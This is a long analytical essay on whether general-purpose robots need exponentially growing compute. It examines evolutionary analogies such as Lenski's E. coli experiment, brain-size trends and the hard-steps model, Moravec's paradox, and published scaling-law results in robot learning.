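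Electrical power is the other constraint. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Brooks, the computers in self-driving cars drew about 2,500 watts in 2019, which he thought made large networks impractical for small robots. Thor draws much less, at 40 to 130 watts, but that is still a burden. A battery that stores one kilowatt-hour would run a 130-watt computer for less than eight hours, even if the motors used no power.

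How long this remains a limit depends on how much calculation a general-purpose robot needs. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 700 watts, and his upper figure of 10¹⁷ would take about 70 kilowatts, far more than a household robot could supply. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the power needed for the middle figure would fall to 130 watts about five years after the H100's release, and for the upper figure after nearly 19 years. Shorter number formats would shorten both times, provided the policy still works with less precise arithmetic.

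## Whether biological evolution depended on exponential growth

Evolution produced animals that can do everything a general-purpose robot should do, so people on both sides of the dispute about computing power cite it. Some describe evolution as exponential and expect robots to repeat it as computers improve. Others reply that evolution was slow and unsteady, and conclude that robots don't need exponential growth either. Both arguments depend on which quantity is supposed to have grown. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Only some biological quantities grow this way, and only for a while.

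### Populations and favoured variants

Populations are the clearest case of exponential growth in biology. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a human population would double every 25 years if it had enough food, but that its food supply would grow only by a fixed amount each period. Charles Darwin applied the idea to elephants, which he thought were the slowest-breeding animals. In later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, he assumed that a pair starts breeding at 30, has six young by the age of 90 and lives to 100. On those assumptions, one pair would have nearly 19 million living descendants after about 745 years, a doubling about every 32 years.

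Darwin's point was that animal populations don't keep growing exponentially, because hunger, disease and predators kill most animals before they breed. The capacity to multiply still matters, because it produces more young than can survive, and natural selection works through which of them survive. But selection doesn't require the population to grow.

A favoured variant of a gene can also spread exponentially, at least at first. Suppose its carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that other members of the species leave. If p is the share of the population that carries the variant, the odds p/(1 − p) multiply by 1 + s in each generation. After t generations,

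p_t/(1 − p_t) = (1 + s)^t × p₀/(1 − p₀).

Suppose a variant with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) starts in one animal in 10,000. Its odds are then 1 to 9,999. For it to reach a 99% share, or odds of 99 to 1, the odds must grow by a factor of 989,901. That takes ln(989,901)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations.

| Share of the population | Generations needed | Growth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 464 | 100-fold |
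| 1% to 50% | 462 | 50-fold |
| 50% to 99% | 462 | About 2-fold |

The variant's odds keep growing exponentially, but its share can't, because it can't exceed 100%. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) recommends tracking the logarithm of the odds for this reason. The logarithm usually rises in a straight line, whereas extending the early exponential growth of the share gives forecasts that are too high once the variant is common.

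The formula also leaves out luck. A single new mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction. The formula describes only how an existing improvement spreads, not how quickly improvements accumulate, which researchers have measured directly in bacteria.

### Fitness in Lenski's flasks

Richard Lenski's laboratory at Michigan State University has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Each population therefore grows exponentially every day, but it has kept evolving for decades without any long-term increase in size.

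The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, and frozen bacteria can be revived to compete against their descendants. Fitness is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of such measurements. One levels off at a fitness of about 1.70 times the ancestor's. The other, which fitted better, is a power law:

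w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950,

where w is fitness and t is the number of generations. This curve has no ceiling, but it rises more and more slowly. It gives 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. Reaching 2 would take about 286,000 generations, and reaching 3 about 20 million.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the two curves on 10,000 further generations, with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling 1.3%. The bacteria were still improving, but more slowly than at first. If fitness had kept growing at the percentage rate of the first 10,000 generations, it would have passed 9 by generation 60,000. Fink and Manhart found the same long-term trend in the experiment's data using a different measure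 of fitness.

One proposed cause of the slowdown is that a helpful mutation tends to add less in bacteria that are already fit. Another is that lineages with different helpful mutations compete with each other, so some of those mutations are lost. We can't tell which matters more from the shape of the curve alone. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing curve hardly distinguishes between rival models, including some in which mutations do not interact directly. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The slowdown is therefore less likely to be peculiar to *E. coli*.

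These organisms live in an unchanging environment, though, while in nature new rivals and climates keep creating new ways to improve. Even in the flasks, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the liquid that its ancestors couldn't use, and followed a different path from then on. The experiment is good evidence that selection doesn't produce exponential improvement by itself, but it can't exclude an exponential trend over hundreds of millions of years.

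### Brains over geological time

The palaeontologist Dale Russell argued for an exponential trend in *Exponential Evolution* (1983), using measures of biological complexity that included the highest level of brain development in each period. Moravec later compared the growth of nervous systems with the growth of computer memory.

| Million years ago | Animals | Neurons | Year when large computers had about as many bits |
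|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 1940 |
| 470 | First fish | 100,000 | 1955 |
| 370 | Amphibians | A few million | 1965 |
| 220 | Small mammals | Several hundred million | After 1985 |
| Under 65 | Early primates | Several billion | 1995 |
| 30 | Apes | 20 billion | 2000 |
| 0 | Humans | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) |

Computers gained about as much in each decade as nervous systems had gained in each hundred million years. Moravec concluded that engineers were "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster than nature had.

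On these figures, neuron numbers doubled about every 20 million years on average, but far from steadily. They rose roughly 300-fold in the first hundred million years and only about tenfold between the small mammals and the early primates. Moravec meant to compare the biggest nervous systems of each period, but by his own account the dinosaurs that lived around those small mammals already had several billion neurons. If dinosaurs replace the small mammals, the count reaches several billion 220 million years ago and then barely changes for 150 million years.

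A rising maximum brain size is weak evidence of a general drive towards bigger brains. Moravec himself thought new designs were as likely to be simpler as more complex. Life began near the simple end, where competition is fierce, so the upper limit tends to rise even if most lineages evolve in no particular direction. *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life*, a discussion of the search for aliens, quotes a related objection that New Zealand, Madagascar, South America and other lands spent tens of millions of years in isolation, and none produced animals more human-like than those it started with.

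*Children of time* makes the best case that evolution did depend on exponential growth. All the preconditions of technological intelligence appeared within roughly the last 102 million years, and the paper proposes that this happened because the variety of life grew exponentially, which widened the range of minds and behaviour. This would be a real link between exponential growth and intelligence, but it depends on estimating the growth of variety from fossils. Younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved, which exaggerates recent growth.

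The record for human ancestors is better. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that endocranial volume rose from about 350 millilitres to 1,499 over seven million years, or one doubling every 3.3 million years on average. The growth was uneven, with long pauses and some shrinkage at the end. *Homo floresiensis* was one exception. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that this species, which lived on an Indonesian island less than 100,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated tools.

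Two statistical studies nonetheless found acceleration. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, a model of accelerating growth in a consistent direction best fitted brain size relative to body size. It beat the next model by only 1.45 points, and statisticians usually treat a gap of less than two as weak evidence. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mostly within species and faster in recent lineages. This is hard to reconcile with *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, which treats the pauses as evidence against gradual growth of this kind. Even if growth did accelerate, it wasn't necessarily exponential, since many other curves also steepen.

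The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. In this respect it is a scaled-up primate brain, which could further support the view that scale is enough. But the primate layout had to come first, since a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms. And monkeys could already climb, grasp and pick fruit before humans evolved, so most of the physical skill that robots lack came before the additional neurons.

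### Milestones that speed up and milestones that don't

The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes all of history as "exponential". His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of evolution builds on the products of the last, so each takes less time. In Kurzweil (2007), DNA took billions of years, the body plans of animals then took 10 or 20 million, *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand, and the first tools tens of thousands. On his logarithmic graph, these milestones and later inventions fall close to a straight line.

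Critics objected that Kurzweil had picked milestones to fit the line. He responded with 14 lists by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The trend therefore doesn't depend on his own choice of points, but it could still arise because everyone who makes such a list remembers recent events in more detail. If people name a few events from the last century, a few from the last ten thousand years and a few from the last billion, history will seem to speed up towards the present, just as it would have seemed to speed up towards 1700 for someone making a list then.

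A different selection can make progress appear to slow down. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) compares his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. He thinks he has seen less change. Nordmann chose his inventions too, so his comparison measures progress no better than Kurzweil's graph, but it shows how much the choice matters.

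The physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps model produces another pattern from the history of life. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his argument and disputes it. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared earlier. He inferred that it is much longer, and that Earth was lucky.

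In this model, a hard step is one whose average waiting time exceeds the time available, T. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the last step therefore comes at an average of n/(n + 1) of the available time, which is halfway for one step and five-sixths of the way for five. The gaps between steps average T/(n + 1), even if some steps are much harder than others.

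*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, but in a typical success the three hardest locks each take about the same time, around a quarter of an hour or slightly more. An observer who hears only about successes can't tell which lock was the hardest.

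Earth's record fits the hard-steps model fairly well. Newer estimates give complex life another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, so humans appeared 70–80% of the way through the available time. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps and 5.5 billion habitable years. The longest gap is only two to three times the shortest.

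Kurzweil's milestones and the hard-steps candidates both come from Earth's history, but the milestones get closer together over time and the candidates are roughly evenly spaced. Kurzweil's list has many events from the last half-billion years, while the hard-steps list has one. Researchers chose both sets after the fact, so neither spacing can establish the underlying pace of evolution.

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five steps was improbable. A step may look unique because other lineages that took it died out and left no trace, or because the first lineage to take it occupied the available niche and shut out later ones. For example, plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but then they found that an amoeba had done it separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species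 of this kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognized a second origin.

On this view, humans appeared late because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that three to nine hard steps explain the main facts reasonably well. Neither explanation, whether the delay was due to luck or to a lack of oxygen, involves an exponentially growing resource.

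### How much searching evolution did

If engineers tried to evolve intelligence in computers, they would need to know how much computation biological evolution took. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate from the number of neurons alive at one time. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons operating for up to a billion years.

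The computing power needed to simulate one neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, while more abstract models need less and more detailed ones need more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The low end looks like a mistake, because their least demanding model uses about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, and simulating 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than life would take 10³⁴. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they wrote, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

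Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains her framework, which treats compute as the main bottleneck for AI and uses quantities from biology to guess how much is needed. The largest of these is the "evolution anchor". About 10¹⁶ seconds passed between the first animals with neurons and humans, and Cotra assumed 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at a time:

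10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is equivalent to 1 FLOP per second for each of Shulman and Bostrom's neurons, so the two estimates nearly agree once the low end is corrected. A billion Thor robot computers running at full speed would need about three billion years to do this much computation, even if each of their four-bit operations counted as a FLOP.

Cotra regarded 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, and the real requirement is probably lower because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it involved things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an engineer who avoided such waste might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no basis for choosing among these figures. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would make the task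 easy for existing machines, while a reduction of 5 would leave it hopeless, so the estimate gives almost no guidance about when computers will be fast enough.

It also leaves out the world in which the animals lived, whose physics a computer would have to calculate. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum exchange about Cotra's number, one participant suggests that this needn't take much computation, because an AI could play fairly simple games for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise propose an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning more than fast reflexes or sharp vision.

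That may be sensible for an AI that proves theorems, but a robot needs reflexes and vision. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if engineers used real robots in place of simulated animals, repeating the important steps at real-world speed might take millions of years. The evolution anchor is therefore too low an estimate for robots, though it might not be for purely mental work.

### The problem of observer selection

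All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, the inhabitants of a successful planet would find that evolution had produced them, so we can't infer in any simple way from human existence whether the search was easy.

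Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find that your room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the people created. Your room number was certain to be that low after heads but had only a 1% chance of being so after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This multiplies the odds of tails by a hundred, which cancels the effect of your low room number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

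Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. Many people find it suspicious that such a strong conclusion about biology needs so little biological evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't support this inference, but it leaves room for evidence from traits that evolved more than once or outside the human line. Intelligence in octopuses can count as evidence, for example, because the existence of human observers guarantees intelligence only among our own ancestors.

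The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to Mills and colleagues. The evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck is therefore better for sight and skilled movement than for human-level reasoning, which has appeared only once. But all these animals inherited neurons and some of the same genes for eyes from shared ancestors, and evolving those may have required luck.

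### From evolution to robots

The argument that robots will improve exponentially because evolution did rests on a doubtful biological premise. The quantities that clearly grow exponentially are the number of organisms and the ratio of a favoured variant to its alternatives, and neither measures ability. Brain size comes closer, but it grew irregularly.

Moravec's version has a further difficulty, because it treats exponential growth as a result, while the argument about computing power treats it as an ingredient. He believed that nature experimented at a roughly steady rate while the complexity of brains grew exponentially, and he expected a steady engineering effort to produce the same kind of growth in robots.

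Exponential growth in an input doesn't guarantee exponential growth in the result. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, pointed out in 2018 that chess programs had improved almost linearly for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, which weakens the comparison. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the odds against a fixed opponent did grow exponentially. Progress in robots can also be measured in either way. When a policy goes from 90% to 99% reliability, it gains nine percentage points and its odds of success become eleven times better.

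The ten-million-fold speed-up compares neurons with bits of memory. By that measure Thor, with about a trillion bits, already has ten times the figure in Moravec's row for humans. He conceded that the pairing of bits with neurons was arbitrary and that only the rate of growth mattered. If so, the comparison shows only that computer memory grew quickly, which is not in dispute. Moravec also changed how he matched robots to animals. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a robot with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010 and thought a billion operations per second would be enough for it. By 2003 his figure for the first universal robots was ten times higher.

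Evolution's success without growth in compute also doesn't show that robots can do without it. Evolution could proceed at a steady pace because it started with so much, by these estimates up to 10²⁵ neurons, hundreds of millions of years and a physical world for trial and error. Engineers have far less of all three and want results within decades, but they can copy finished designs and skip most of the search. Whether they need more compute than they already have depends on their engineering methods and can't be determined from the history of life.

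The soundest of the three inferences is the more cautious one, that evolution proves only that general-purpose robots are possible. A human body runs on food and can wash dishes and wire buildings, so no law of physics forbids a machine that does the same. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce it too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this argument holds only if intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. The intelligence of octopuses and crows gives some support for this, so evolution is evidence for slightly more than bare possibility. But evolution built whole animals, with skin full of sensors and muscles that heal, and their existence is no evidence that a better-trained policy would be enough for a robot with today's hands.

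### Moravec's paradox

Evolution might also indicate which abilities will be hardest to build. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", which is now called Moravec's paradox because people find reasoning harder. As evidence, he noted that by the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but a robot that moved the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

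He explained the difference by how long each ability had been evolving. Human ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection had made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people were bad at it in absolute terms and machines could easily catch up.

Moravec's paradox has held up well for household work, since current language models reason fluently but still can't load a dishwasher. It has weaker support as a general law. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, notes that it rests on observation rather than theory. The observations were also selective, because chess and theorem-proving have exact rules and need little knowledge of the world. Moravec's own essay mentions a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, which is a failure of reasoning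 rather than perception or movement. The paradox may really reflect a difference between closed and open-ended problems.

The explanation from age, that older skills are harder to engineer, is hard to reconcile with the order in which machines acquired their skills. Vision is much older than language, yet computers became good at recognizing objects in photographs several years before they could hold a conversation. Walking is much older than handling tools and dishes, yet it was the easy part of Artificial Analysis's test of simulated housework. The time evolution spent on a trait also doesn't measure how difficult the trait is. Selection may have worked on vision for so long because seeing well was always an advantage.

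Lambert suggests another possible reason for the gap: data was abundant for language but not for robotics. He thinks enough data might eventually overcome the paradox, though he doubts that skills would carry over to new environments. If he is right about the cause, robots are clumsy less because our instincts are old than because nobody had a reason to record how hands move.

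## What scaling laws in robot learning show

Much of the hope that robots will improve with computing power comes from language models. As developers trained these models with more compute and data, the models' error fell along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. Developers could therefore estimate how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. Researchers have since found similar curves in robot learning, but most of them describe something narrower than the ability to do physical work.

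### The formula and its diminishing returns

A common form of the law, which *Physical AI* takes from language modelling, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on examples left out of its training. For a robot policy, it is usually the error in predicting a recorded movement. N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers fit to their results. Training compute, C, depends on N and D. For a language model, it is about six operations per setting for each piece of data, or C ≈ 6ND.

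The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. Each halving of the last term takes four times as much data if β is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if β is 0.1. Language models have small exponents. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) cites an early study that found an exponent of 0.05 for compute, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2²⁰). Such slow improvement was still useful to the makers of language models, because some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

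Strict sufficiency is the claim that more compute is enough with today's methods, data and bodies, so D is fixed. In the formula, a larger model then shrinks only the term A/N^α, and the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β. Compute could get past that limit only if training again on the same data worked as well as training on new data.

### Three assumptions that robots strain

According to *Physical AI*, using a scaling law to plan a budget assumes that every piece of data is equally informative, that compute is the only cost, and that a lower loss means a better model.

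The first fails because robot recordings resemble one another. Thirty images a second of one arm approaching one cup contain far less information than their number suggests, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. Even language models gain little from going over the same text more than about four times. *Mind to Hand* (Astribot Team, 2025), a report on the robot policy Lumo-1, applied a law designed for this situation. It replaces D with an effective amount of data,

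D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repetitions and R* is a fitted constant. The first few repetitions count almost as much as new data, but D′ can never exceed U × (1 + R*). If R* were 10, for illustration, ten repetitions would be worth 6.3 fresh copies of the dataset, and endless repetition would never be worth more than ten. The law closely predicted Lumo-1's loss on the company's own pick-and-place recordings, though Astribot didn't test whether it also predicted success. On this evidence, compute can stretch a robot dataset, but only so far.

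C also leaves out the cost of the robots, their operators, and the people who put the objects back after each attempt. Even for language models, it was hard to work out how to divide a compute budget. The first major study concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models, while a later one concluded that model size and data should grow equally. Researchers then traced most of the disagreement to how the studies had counted parameters and compute and how they had tuned the training, so a fitted exponent depends partly on how it was measured.

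The third assumption matters most for robots. *Physical AI* cites the robomimic study, in which the version of a policy with the lowest loss did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate. One likely reason is that the loss averages over every recorded moment, and most of these are easy movements through open air. But whether the gripper catches the handle depends on a few millimetres at the moment of contact.

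Long tasks further weaken the link between loss and success, because one mistake can cause others. Suppose a policy has a probability ε of making an error at each step in familiar situations, and one error can leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task. In a task of T steps, it has T chances to make such an error, and each error can lead to up to T bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps can be on the order of T²ε. If ε is one in 10,000, that is about one bad step in a task of 100 steps, but about 100 in a task of 1,000. This is the worst case, in which the policy never recovers. Still, two policies with the same loss can have very different success rates if one has longer tasks.

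### Early evidence: variety and quantity

Sartor and Thompson made the first broad attempt to measure scaling in robotics. They searched 327 papers, most of them from 2023 and 2024, for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. Only 13% of the papers contained such experiments. They fitted a separate power law to each experiment with at least three data points and concluded that robots improve as each of the three increases, and faster than language models do.

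That conclusion is weaker than the number of papers suggests. A power law with a floor has three constants, so it can usually pass exactly through three points, and a perfect fit to three points proves nothing. All 24 experiments on compute came from a single paper. The original researchers reported the success rates, some from simulation and some from real robots. Researchers are also more likely to publish experiments in which scaling helped.

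Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled test, also in 2024, which *Physical AI* summarizes. They recorded demonstrations with handheld grippers, trained a separate policy for each task, and tested the policies on a real robot in new places with new objects. Performance followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place eventually stopped helping. Sartor and Thompson report that the exponents were between 0.446 and 0.844, so ten times as many places or objects would cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 64–86%. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach about 90% success on two tasks. However, these rapid improvements were measured on one task at a time, and a general-purpose robot needs to perform thousands of tasks.

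In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied GO-1, a policy pretrained on many tasks. Some of the researchers work for AgiBot, whose robots recorded the training data. The team pretrained GO-1 on up to a million demonstrations, fine-tuned it on four tasks (wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich), and scored it on real robots. The score gives partial credit for each action, so it isn't a success rate. It rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million.

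They fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect score,

y = 1.24 x^(−0.08),

where x is the number of demonstrations. The fit is close, but it has only four points. One of them is partly artificial, because a power law has no value at zero, and for the policy without pretraining they had to use the number of fine-tuning demonstrations instead. Taken literally, the curve reaches a score of 0.9 at about 46 trillion demonstrations. The measurements at 100,000 and one million alone imply a slightly steeper exponent, 0.10, and about 1.5 trillion. Neither number is a sensible forecast so far beyond the data. They do make it implausible that GO-1 could master even these four tasks through quantity alone.

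Other changes raised scores without adding data. Shi and colleagues selected a tenth of the demonstrations in three ways. A sample from a tenth of the settings gave a score of 0.33, and one from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test gave 0.36. A sample spread across all tasks and settings gave 0.46, although fewer of its demonstrations contained the skills in the test. They also found that operators had performed the same movements at different speeds, which lowered the policy's score. Correcting for speed raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

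### Tests on tens of thousands of hours

Companies have since collected far more data than universities could. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes policies that trained on up to 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The company fitted the law

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next movement after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants. This version has no floor, so with enough data the predicted error would shrink to nothing. That can't be exactly right, since two people never fold a shirt with identical movements, and the law can hold only over a limited range.

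Generalist AI also measured success on real robots, using blind comparisons between policies. More pretraining raised the success rate of policies fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from policies that combined pretraining with all the available task data, more than 550 hours. These tests show that success tends to rise with pretraining, but the power law describes only prediction error. The company ran all the tests itself, on tasks it chose. A robot that needs hundreds of hours of demonstrations to do a new job reliably is also far from general-purpose.

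The GEN-0 experiments give one good reason to think compute is necessary. Policies with about 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept learning. Researchers had seen language models stop improving in this way only at around 10 million parameters. Generalist AI connects the difference to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skill needs a larger model to develop at all. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of model were trained on such different data. But if a small network can't absorb more data, collecting it is a waste of money unless there is also compute to train a larger one.

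The clearest results on real robots come from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) presents a policy pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. The scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of those hours, because the team lacked the compute for more. After pretraining, Xiaomi gave each version of the policy the same further training on robots, then tested it on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. The places and objects in these tests were new to the policy.

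| Pretraining data | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of data, the success rate rose from 61% with 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

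These figures allow a rough calculation that Xiaomi did not publish. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which implies an exponent of about 0.30. That curve gives 69% success at 10,000 hours, which matches the measured rate. If the curve continued, the policy would reach 90% at about 400,000 hours, which a large company could collect, and 99% at about 800 million hours. According to Xiaomi Robotics' web page on the model, the gains show "no signs of saturation". This is correct in the sense that the curve hasn't flattened, but performance that follows a power law can keep improving and still improve too slowly to reach the reliability that a home robot needs.

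All four tasks were also part of the robot training, so the test covered new places but no new tasks. To test new tasks, Xiaomi fine-tuned the policy on four more jobs, with an average of less than ten hours of data per job. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. With four times the data, the average rose to 85%, but success at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60%. Each printer figure comes from ten attempts, so the fall reflects one extra failure. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, so single points on a robot scaling curve are not very reliable.

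### A law in compute itself

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, is the closest thing to a direct test of strict sufficiency. It measures how the quality of a world model depends on training compute. A world model predicts, in a compressed numerical form, what the robot's cameras will show if the robot moves in a given way. To choose a movement, the computer tries many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a photograph of the goal.

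The team trained models with 22 million to 8 billion settings, using between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. The data stayed the same, 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. For each amount of compute they took the lowest prediction error that any model size had achieved, and fitted

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C).

The term with γ lets the exponent change as compute grows. The researchers fitted the constants on models with up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. On recordings from a real robot, the predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary power law. Few robot studies have tested a scaling law this way, and the result is good evidence that compute improves a robot's world model predictably.

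The same fit suggests that little improvement is left. The floor E is 0.218 for the real robot, and with the published constants the formula gives an error of about 0.234 at 10²² FLOP. Even unlimited compute would then remove less than a tenth of the remaining error. Zholus and colleagues explain that the models were trained several times over on a fixed set of recordings, and they expect further progress to need more, and more varied, data. The floor is uncertain, since the ordinary power law puts it at 0.182. In simulated kitchens the difference is larger, with a floor of 0.171 from the first formula and 0.075 from the ordinary power law. But the power law predicted the performance of the larger models less well.

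A change in training lowered the floor. At first the models learned to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, and they planned erratically on longer tasks. In simulation, a model with 300 million settings was better at reaching around an obstacle than one with a billion. When the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead, partly with sharper images, both the error and its floor fell, and performance on the obstacle task rose with compute. The floor in a scaling law is therefore a limit for one method with one dataset, not for robots in general.

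With the better training, new abilities appeared at different levels of compute. In simulation, the models could move the hand to a target from about 10²⁰ FLOP, and do so while holding an object from about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They learned to avoid obstacles between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. No model below about 10²² FLOP could push an object towards a target, so for this method, at least, even simple manipulation requires a minimum amount of compute.

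Success on a real arm also rose with model size, but it remained low. Without fine-tuning for these tasks, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and put it down elsewhere in 27%. Each plan took several seconds to compute on several data-centre chips, so the result depended on far more computing power than a robot carries.

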